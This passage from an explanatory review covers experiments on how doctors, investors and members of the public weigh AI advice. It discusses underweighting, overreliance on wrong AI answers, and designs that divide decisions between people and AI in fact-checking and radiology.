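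Only those two of the 25 characteristics were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The link with a clinic's use of technology is therefore tentative. With 179 doctors, the study could also have missed modest differences in the other characteristics. But it found no evidence that the doctors who ignored the AI were unusually good or bad at their jobs.

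The gap also does not seem to arise because doctors thought the dipstick was more accurate than the stated figures. At the start of the survey, they estimated its sensitivity at about 76% and its specificity at about 50%, both lower than the figures they later received. Even among doctors who had underestimated both, the AI moved beliefs 5.5 points less than the dipstick did.

### Distrust of AI or of anything new

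Doctors have used the dipstick for years and have learned a rule for interpreting it, but the AI tool was new to them. Huang and colleagues think the lack of such a rule for the AI tool explains why doctors treated its positive and negative results alike. If so, doctors might make the same mistake with a new blood test. The experiment did not include an unfamiliar test without AI, so it can't separate distrust of AI from caution about new tools.

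The doctors' written comments suggest that those who ignored the tool did so partly because it was AI. Experience may reduce this resistance, since radiologists in the hospital study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected fewer of their AI tool's findings in the second year of use.

Giving little weight to negative AI results may also be less of a mistake than it appears. The doctors already knew that the nitrite test was negative and that the AI used the dipstick result. If they assumed the dipstick result included nitrite, a negative prediction partly repeated what they knew.

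As an extreme example, suppose the AI gives a positive prediction whenever the strip detects nitrite, which it does in 47% of infected patients and 10% of others. Among patients with a negative nitrite test, a positive AI prediction would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 and a negative one about 0.57. A doctor who starts at a 50% probability of infection should move to 65% after a positive prediction or 36% after a negative one, almost exactly what the estimated weights give.

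It is unlikely that many doctors reasoned this way, because they failed to allow for a much more obvious overlap later in the survey. But the example shows that two tests with the same stated accuracy can deserve different responses, depending on what the doctor already knows.

### AI labels on forecasts, messages and conversations

Investors also seem to discount forecasts that involve AI. *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) reports four experiments with 3,600 Americans. In the main one, participants read a forecast that the US stock market would return 5% over the next year. The wording was the same whether the forecast came from a bank's analysts, from analysts using AI, or from an AI model alone. Participants moved their own expectations towards the forecast, but by less when the analysts had used AI. Participants also found forecasts involving AI less credible.

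An AI label appears to matter less on a message that makes an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but participants were told either that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author. Most believed the label they saw.

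The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. The AI label reduced this effect by 1.0 point compared with the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 2.9 points to an increase of 0.8. These results don't rule out a small penalty for AI, but they are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Danish doctors' 41%. Among older participants, the AI label did reduce the effect, by 3.1 points.

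Boissin and colleagues found no significant effect of the label in debunking conversations. Their 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim, and then discussed it with GPT-4o. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others thought they were talking to an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims.

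The label may not have convinced everyone. Of the participants assigned to the "expert", 45% wrote comments showing they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the source could still matter in other settings.

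Two similar experiments did find a difference. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes one in which people discussed a false political belief with ChatGPT while thinking they were talking to ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. The conversations were effective under all three labels, but the expert label made them more effective and the ChatGPT label did not. This may reflect respect for expertise more than a preference for humans.

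*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports on 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation about the theory reduced belief by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a person. The same model wrote the replies in both cases. Expertise can't explain the difference, because the supposed people were a communication student, a journalist and a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom.

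That difference is probably an overestimate, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. People who are suspicious of their conversation partner may also be harder to persuade, and the researchers did not exclude comparable people from the AI group. If the 87 excluded people had not changed their beliefs at all, including them would have cut the human label's advantage from about 6 points to less than 2.

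### Whether arguments make the label matter less

The table compares belief change under the AI label with belief change under the other label in each experiment.

| Experiment | What people received | Alternative to the AI label | Belief change with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A positive or negative result | Familiar dipstick | 41% smaller |
| Stradi and Verdickt | A short forecast | Human analysts | Smaller when analysts used AI |
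| Gallegos and colleagues | A persuasive message | Human policy expert | No significant difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | A conversation | An "expert" | No significant difference |
| Goel | A conversation | Human expert | Smaller |
| *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* | A conversation | A student, journalist or trainee | 43% smaller |

The results may be mixed because the label matters more when people have to take a signal on trust, as with fact-checks that give only a verdict, than when they can judge an argument. This is an inference from comparing the experiments, none of which tested it directly.

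People's opinion of a source, whether favourable or not, may influence them more when they have nothing else to judge. Experiments with bare estimates provide some support for this. When Logg, Minson and Moore attached different labels to the same guess at a man's weight, the label clearly changed how much people relied on it, and they relied on it more when it was attributed to an algorithm.

The COVID-19 experiment is the main evidence against the idea that source labels matter less when people receive arguments. Participants received several rounds of argument, yet the label made about as much difference as it did for the Danish doctors. Some of that difference may be real even after allowing for the excluded participants. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its effect by 28%, so arguments don't make the source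 irrelevant. Participants who saw the warning wrote more and argued back more, so they seem to have examined the arguments more critically instead of ignoring them. However, a specific accusation of bias is stronger than a plain AI label, and most of ChatGPT's effect remained despite the warning.

The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label on short science posts made false posts seem more credible and correct ones less so. A general distrust of AI would have made both seem less credible.

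Differences in stakes could also explain the pattern. The two largest penalties for AI came from experiments about health, where people may be more careful about whom they listen to. The experiments that found no significant difference mostly covered less personal topics. Attitudes to AI may also have changed between mid-2024, when Gallegos and colleagues collected their data, and the Danish survey more than a year later.

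One experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the label and the reasons separately. Doctors would judge the same patients using a result labelled as coming from either an AI tool or an equally unfamiliar laboratory test. Half of each group would also see reasons for the result, worded identically for both sources. If reasons make the label matter less, the gap between the AI and the laboratory test should be smaller among the doctors who see them. If the stakes matter instead, the gap should be the same whether or not doctors see reasons, but shrink when the cases are trivial.

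Such an experiment would need a large sample. If the answers varied as much as they did in Denmark, a sample of 372 doctors would be enough to detect the gap disappearing, but would miss a 50% reduction about half the time. *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025) describes a registered trial that covers part of the design. Its participants judge 15 medical cases before and after ChatGPT recommends treatments, with or without an explanation. All the advice comes from AI, so the trial can show whether explanations make people respond more to the advice, but not whether they reduce the effect of the label.

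## Wrong AI answers and what people learn from them

The radiologists and the Danish doctors gave AI too little weight. In other experiments people made the opposite mistake, overreliance, which means following AI output when it is wrong or less reliable than one's own judgement. Someone who accepts nine in ten of an AI's correct answers and nine in ten of its wrong ones is not telling the two apart, so accepting most of the correct answers does not by itself show that a person is using AI well.

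### Film questions the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say "I don't know". The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that an LLM would have little text to learn them from. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

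Some participants could ask an AI about each question before answering, and the rest had no AI. In an experiment with 310 people, "I don't know" made up 44% of responses without AI and 3% with it. Across all groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. Average confidence, measured in only one experiment, was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents these results together, but they come from different experiments.

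The drop in "I don't know" responses can explain only a little of the increase in confidence. Participants rated their confidence even after giving that response, so giving it less often could have raised the average. In that experiment, "I don't know" made up 17% of responses without AI. Even if all of those had been rated zero, the other responses would have averaged about 36, less than half the figure with AI.

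Many participants who used the AI must have given up an answer that would have been correct. If they had used it only when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", they would have got at least as many questions right as the group without it, but they got about a third as many. Some of the answers they gave up would have been lucky guesses, though. For example, the researchers accepted green, brown or blue as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

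### Paying people to be right

In three of the experiments, some participants, chosen at random, gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the results with and without this payment.

| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
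| AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, with reminders of the payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, with reminders of the payment | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI answer shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people a little more careful with the AI. In the experiment with reminders, they asked it about 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 without payment. They also got more answers right, but still far fewer than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

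People lost money by following the AI. With payment and reminders, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, for an average loss of 3 cents over six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, for an average loss of 36 cents. Anyone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

### What a test with only wrong answers cannot show

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants had no record of the AI's accuracy. Under the payment rule, giving an answer was worthwhile if it had more than a 50% chance of being right, so someone who expected the AI to be right more often than that had good reason to use its answer instead of saying "I don't know". That expectation would have been more accurate for better models. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5,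 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the other five.

A test with only wrong answers also can't show whether people accept correct answers more readily, or whether having the AI helps them overall. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested both in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had set up to randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

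In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants with access to the AI consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% of those for which the AI had the correct answer and 31.5% of those for which it had the wrong one. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

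The 79.8% figure overstates how often the AI misled people, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If wrong answers affected only the people who asked for them, they reduced accuracy by about 27 percentage points when people consulted the AI.

Even so, the AI helped on balance. People's accuracy was 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Because it was right about half the time, their accuracy averaged 51%, compared with 46% alone. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, it would have to be right only about 36% of the time for them to do as well as they did alone. People can therefore rely too much on an AI's wrong answers and still do better with it than without it, but the film experiments could measure only the harm from wrong answers.

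People can also become better at telling good AI advice from bad, instead of just more suspicious of it. In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave offered some participants a bonus for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its correct ones (92.2% versus 87.6%).

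The experiment combined the bonus with feedback, so it can't show which of them worked. Payment alone had a small effect on the film questions, which may suggest that feedback matters more. But people can check a puzzle's answer by working through it, which they can't do with a half-remembered film.

### Learning from an AI's record

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 Americans used a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

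The Bayesian benchmark for this task treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations:

$$\text{new belief} = \frac{S p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

Here p₀ is the starting belief, S is the number of imagined earlier observations behind it, and c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the AI has given since. If someone starts at 70% with S = 10, one wrong answer should lower their belief to 7/11, or 64%. To estimate S, the researchers asked people before each task what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. When the replies were unusable, the researchers generally assumed a value for S.

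Biswas and colleagues found that people's reported beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. The person in the example would have stopped at 67%. People also seem to have moved less than they expected to, since the benchmark relies mostly on their own predictions of how they would react.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), looked at individual reports and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs did not change at all after feedback. The slope, or how far reports moved for each point the benchmark required, was 0.494 overall. Among the reports that moved, it was 0.949, close to the ideal value of 1.

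An unchanged report does not necessarily mean an unchanged belief, so we cannot conclude from reports alone that people either ignore feedback or learn from it almost perfectly. Suppose someone starts at 70%, lowers their belief by 3 points after each of three errors, and rounds their reports to the nearest ten. Their beliefs are 67%, 64% and 61%, but they report 70%, 60% and 60%. The first and third reports show no change and the second shows a drop of 10 points, although the belief fell by 3 points each time.

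Looking only at the estimates that changed would therefore make this person seem to learn much faster than they do, so Biswas and colleagues treat 0.949 as a description of the data and not as a learning rate. People may also leave the slider alone because they are tired, since this experiment asked for 30 estimates.

The participants who never changed their reports had something to learn. On average, their starting estimates were about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, and the feedback they received was as surprising as everyone else's. Their later decisions could help show whether they learned from it without changing their reports. If someone keeps reporting 70% but stops letting the AI answer, their belief has probably changed. The reanalysis did not model beliefs and decisions together in this way.

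### Applying the lesson to other tasks

Experience with an AI on one task can mislead people about another. Biswas and colleagues found that people whose belief about the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. The researchers treat this as an error because the tasks were unrelated. Some carryover seems reasonable when the same AI does every task, but it can lead to mistakes if the AI's accuracy varies between tasks as much as it did here. Someone who has just watched it fail at grammar may be too sceptical of its answers about pictures.

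People also misjudge which tasks will be difficult for an AI. In *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), 911 people predicted how ChatGPT would do on school mathematics questions. They expected it to do worse on questions that people find harder. ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them.

This mistaken assumption also affects what people learn from a single answer. When a person fails an easy question, we learn that they will probably fail harder ones. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people reasoned the same way about ChatGPT, and lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one. More feedback may not correct people's misjudgments if they draw the wrong conclusion from each result. Newer models make different mistakes, so the mismatch between people's expectations and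 the models' performance may have changed since 2024.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

A simpler approach is to tell people how often the AI is right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their estimate.

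The researchers told roughly half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. In every round, they also reminded this group that the AI correctly identified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. They told the other participants nothing about its accuracy.

The information changed participants' beliefs about the AI only slightly. Afterwards, the informed group estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 68.2% and the uninformed group at 67.0%, which is not a significant difference. The informed group did think that "over 21" verdicts were right more often (70.9% versus 65.1%). But both groups used the AI's verdicts in much the same way, and their final answers were about equally accurate.

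One likely reason is that the uninformed group's guess was already fairly close to 76%, so people had little to correct when told the figure. A stronger test would be to tell people the accuracy of an AI that is much better or worse than they expect.

The AI's "under 21" verdicts were more reliable than its "over 21" verdicts, but the more detailed figures were easy to misread as showing the opposite. The AI said "under 21" for 70% of the younger people and 17.5% of the older ones, a likelihood ratio of 4, compared with 2.75 for an "over 21" verdict. Both groups thought that "over 21" verdicts were right more often. The Danish doctors made a similar mistake with negative AI results.

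### How people can both underweight and over-rely on AI

The participants in the face experiment were not experts, but they underweighted the AI much as the radiologists did, so expertise is not necessary for underweighting. The AI was more accurate than 98% of them were on their own, yet they left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged after seeing its answer. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, but adopting every AI answer would have raised it to 76%.

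The same response to AI can lead to both underweighting and overreliance. Suppose an AI's answer to a yes-or-no question has a likelihood ratio of 9, but two people treat the ratio as 1.8, underweighting it as heavily as the radiologists seem to have done. The first has no idea of the answer, so they move from 50% to 64% confidence in the AI's answer and adopt it, even when it is wrong. The second is an expert who was 80% sure of the opposite answer. They are still 69% sure of it and keep it, although Bayes' rule would have lowered their confidence to 31%.

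An experimenter who recorded only final answers would find that the first person always followed the AI and the second ignored it. Most participants in the film experiments were probably in a situation like the first person's, while doctors are more often in one like the second's.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because people's average confidence in the film experiment was 76%, not 64%. People who knew little about a film may have barely discounted the AI's answer. That would fit Yaniv's finding that students who knew more gave advice less weight, but knowledgeable people may also differ in other ways. None of these experiments taught a random half of the participants about the subject and then compared how the two groups used the AI, so it remains a conjecture that knowledge itself makes people discount the AI's answers.

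The evidence about confidence in one's own judgement is similar. Biswas and colleagues found that more confident people let the AI answer less often, even when they thought it equally accurate. Jones and colleagues found that people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. Neither team changed people's confidence experimentally.

People sometimes revise even confident first opinions after seeing an AI's answer. When participants in the face experiment put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI's answer was "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 32%. If the AI's answer was independent evidence, even a person who started at 10% should have risen to only 23%. People who started just under 50% moved by about 8 points, when they should have moved by more than 20. The large changes may still have been sensible if people's confident first estimates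 were often wrong.

Participants in the face experiment also had to give an estimate before seeing the AI's answer, whereas people answering film questions or solving puzzles could ask the AI first. Committing to an answer may make people more reluctant to change it. However, radiologists overall seem to have given the AI too little weight, even though most of them saw each X-ray only once and had no earlier answer to defend.

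Jones and colleagues tested the form of the advice more directly and found that an LLM persuaded more people when it argued for an answer than when it only named one. In the film experiments, it made little difference whether people requested the AI's answer or saw it automatically, although this compares separate groups of participants. Radiologists might give more weight to an AI that explained its predictions in words, but this is conjecture.

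Experiments have also varied what is at stake when people make errors, but only with small sums of money. Paying people 10 cents per answer reduced overreliance slightly, and a larger bonus combined with feedback reduced it more. No real patient's treatment depended on the answers of the Danish doctors or the radiologists, so the risk of harming patients may not explain why they underweighted AI. They may have brought caution from their everyday work into the experiments, but neither study tested this.

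## Dividing decisions between people and AI

A designer who cannot get people to weigh an AI's output correctly can still choose which decisions to give them. The AI could decide some cases by itself and leave the rest to a person, who may or may not see its prediction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) developed a method for finding the best division and tested it on members of the public who judged whether statements were true.

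### Where following the AI would be more accurate

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements about facts in Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. GPT-4o could not search the web, but participants could search Google. They gave their own probability, which counted as an answer of "true" if it was above 50%, and then learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities increased their chance of winning $20.

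The researchers had calibrated the AI, so about 80% of the statements it gave an 80% chance of being true were true. They explained this to participants in the instructions.

Call the AI's probability x. The method depends on one function:

$$V(x) = \Pr(\text{a person who sees } x \text{ answers correctly})$$

Someone who follows the AI answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below. The probability that they are right is the larger of x and 1 − x. The table compares the two at five values of x.

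| AI's probability (x) | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who see x, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. But they did better than the AI when x was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range.

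If the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, people who correctly weigh that against their own evidence should be right at least max{x, 1 − x} of the time on average, because they go against the AI only when their evidence makes the opposite answer more likely. For 100 statements that the AI puts at 81%, answering "true" every time gives 81 correct answers, but participants got only 79. When they went against the AI, they must have been wrong more often than right, so they were giving the AI too little weight compared with their own information.

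Careless answers would also lower V(x), so some of the shortfall may be unrelated to how people weigh evidence. In either case, accuracy would rise if the AI judged these statements by itself.

### Five ways to divide the work

To predict how well a design will work, the researchers assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, whether it describes one statement or the average of a group. If people know only that 57% of a group of statements are true, they should do as well as people who see 57% for a single statement. Their predicted accuracy is therefore V(57%), which is 64%.

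In September 2024, the researchers tested five designs on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every design. The table shows each design's accuracy across all statements, including those the AI settled.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |
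| People decide everything | One of three AI averages (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides below 33% and above 69%, people decide the rest | The AI's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides below about 40% and above about 67%, people decide the rest | Only the average for the remaining statements (57%) | 74.8% | 74.7% |

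Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest miss was for people without AI help, who did better than predicted. A likely reason is that the method does not account for people finding the statements the AI is confident about slightly easier too. The prediction for people who saw the exact probability was the earlier group's score, so it tested whether the result would repeat more than whether the method works.

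The best design beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and people with AI help by 2.6 points. Both differences are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of the benefit of involving people came from giving them the right cases. Showing them the AI's probability for those cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that the AI's view of an uncertain case is weak evidence. Someone who already knows that 57% of the remaining statements are true starts with odds of 1.33 to 1 that any one of them is true. If the AI gives a statement a 67% chance of being true, those odds rise by a factor of about 1.5. If it gives a 40% chance, they halve. A quick Google search often provides stronger evidence than that.

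Hiding the AI's view also saved time. Participants spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided every statement themselves and saw the AI's exact probability. The average over all statements fell to 20 seconds when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and to 16 seconds when participants also did not see its view of the remaining statements. Part of the drop from 20 to 16 seconds came from the AI deciding slightly more statements.

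The AI's probability was much more useful when people had to judge every statement, raising their accuracy by 3.5 points. Suppose half of the statements have an x of 24% and half have an x of 81%. According to the first table, people who saw these numbers would be right 76% of the time. If they saw only the average, 52.5%, they would be right about 63% of the time. The three averages worked as well as the exact probabilities, so people mainly needed to know whether the AI strongly favored one answer.

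More precise information does not always help. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced people's effort by nearly 40% and made their decisions less accurate. In the fact-checking experiment, people took about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information.

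### Overrating one's own information

V(x) shows that people relied on the AI too little compared with their own information, but it doesn't show why. They might have distrusted the AI or overvalued their own information, and either mistake can lead to the same answers.

To separate the two, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used participants' answers without AI help to estimate how good their own information was. They then compared the probabilities participants gave after seeing the AI's assessment with the Bayesian benchmark. Participants responded to the AI almost as strongly as they should have, but far too strongly to their own information. Other answers also showed overconfidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

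The estimated weights in the weighted form of Bayes' rule were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for participants' own information, where 1 is correct for both. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. A participant then finds evidence that is 2.5 times as likely if the statement is false as if it is true. Bayes' rule gives odds of 4/2.5, or a 62% chance that the statement is true, so the participant should answer "true". With the estimated weights, the odds are 4^0.8/2.5^1.6, or about 0.7, so the participant gives the statement a 41% chance of being true and answers "false". Correcting only the weight on the AI raises this chance to 48%, and the answer is still "false". Correcting only the weight on the participant's own evidence raises it to 55%, which changes the answer to "true".

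The same was true across the whole experiment. The researchers estimated that, out of a possible gain of 2.2 points in accuracy, correcting participants' overconfidence would add 1.7 and correcting their neglect of the AI would add 0.1. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines information in the same way.

The radiology study reached a different conclusion, with estimated weights of 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologists' own readings. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. The Danish doctors fit this explanation, because they gave the familiar dipstick test about the right weight. Overrating their own judgement therefore cannot explain why they gave the AI less weight.

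However, the two experiments differed in more than the participants' expertise. The fact-checkers knew that the AI was calibrated and learned the right answer after every statement. The radiologists had more reason to be cautious, because the percentages they saw averaged about twice the rate at which the specialists found the conditions.

The studies also measured people's own information differently. The 0.88 is a weight on the probabilities that radiologists reported without AI, which may already have been overconfident, while the 1.6 is a weight on calibrated information. This difference probably does not explain why the studies reached different conclusions, because when the radiology researchers calibrated the reported probabilities first, the weight on them fell to 0.64 instead of rising above 1.

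Some radiologists may still lose part of the AI's benefit by misjudging how accurate they are, since those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. But the measure used for that finding does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. When Martin used one that does, more confident radiologists seemed to gain less, but the result was not statistically significant.

### Radiologists working next to the AI

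In the radiology study, Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide up the X-rays. For each one, either the AI or a radiologist could decide alone, or a radiologist could decide with the AI's prediction. They valued the radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the assumed cost of missing a finding.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, a radiologist should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate division would result in fewer costly errors than leaving every case to an unassisted radiologist, and would save $4.90 of the $10.

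The calculation gives very different results for radiologists who follow Bayes' rule. Once a missed finding costs more than $100, they should work with the AI in many more cases. The argument for separating people from the AI therefore depends on the mistakes people make when using it, and would weaken if training could correct those mistakes.

In both studies, the best design let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people most of the uncertain ones. Seeing the AI's assessments of uncertain cases barely helped the fact-checkers, and it made the radiologists' answers worse, probably because they counted the same evidence twice.

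The radiology result is less secure than the fact-checking result because nobody tested the radiology division on new cases. It also covers only one finding at a time, and a radiologist who still has to check an X-ray for other problems would save little time if the AI ruled out only one. Radiologists who knew they were getting only the difficult cases might also read them differently.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have turned this idea into a proposal for hospitals. Their editorial, described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), sets out three arrangements. In one, the AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In another, the radiologist goes first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, the AI handles some cases alone,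 radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest. A hospital could switch between these, perhaps with the AI going first on overnight chest X-rays and the radiologist going first when teaching trainees.

Only the third arrangement closely resembles what the experiments support. The first two divide up the tasks within a case, which neither experiment tested. The Swedish breast screening trial comes closest to testing the third in practice. Its AI was used to decide whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes with published results, and for a way to certify AI systems for clinical use.

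### Pairs against the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people using AI with people alone and AI alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and combinations did better at creating content. Combinations also tended to do well when people alone were better than the AI, and badly when the AI was better. According to MIT Sloan, Malone said many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

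The meta-analysis sets a demanding standard, because a combination can fail it even when the AI helps people. In the fact-checking experiment, people were right 68.9% of the time alone and 72.3% of the time when they saw the AI's probability, but the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Dividing the cases between people and the AI raised accuracy to 74.9%, higher than either achieved alone. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against giving people AI advice on every decision and expecting them to do better than the AI alone. It is much weaker evidence against combining people and AI in other ways.

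*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier studies in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. In those studies, people with AI help were never more accurate than the AI alone.

The result may also depend on whether people have a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses all 74 studies from the meta-analysis and finds that most did not help participants learn how to use the AI. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants whether their answers had been right. When the AI explained its answers, the combinations outperformed the better of the human or the AI alone if participants also got this feedback, and did worse than the better of the two if participants did not get it.

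The studies being compared differ in many ways, so the feedback may not have caused the improvement. The fact-checking experiment suggests that feedback is not enough by itself. Its participants learned the right answer after every statement and still did worse than the AI on the cases where the AI was confident.

### What a better AI changes

The experiments in the meta-analysis are old by AI standards. If combining people with AI reduces accuracy mainly when the AI is more accurate than the person, it should do so more often as AI improves.

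V(x) describes people, so researchers can combine it with a newer AI's probabilities to predict how well each design would work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that could search the web. The table shows their predictions for a sample of 5,000 statements.

| Design | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
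| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases people decide under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still decide roughly one case in seven, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a point. Letting them decide every case would lower it by 3.4 points.

Even the small gain may be an overestimate. The participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, which probably explains some of their advantage on the statements it was unsure about. Sol can already search, so the statements it is unsure about are likely to be hard for people to look up too. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from incorrect or ambiguous labels in the database.

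### The case for keeping a person in every decision

All of these designs depend on the AI's probabilities being accurate. In the 2025 version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky point out that they calibrated the AI, so people could not add value by correcting its miscalibration. An AI in ordinary use may be overconfident, which would change the best way to divide decisions between people and the AI.

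Suppose that people who see an AI estimate of 81% accept 90% of the true statements and catch 32% of the false ones, which would give them the observed accuracy of 79%. If the AI is overconfident and only 65% of these statements are true, following the AI gives the right answer 65% of the time, while people are right about 70% of the time. People become the better choice once fewer than 76% of the statements are true, so in this example overconfidence of about five points is enough to reverse the decision to automate.

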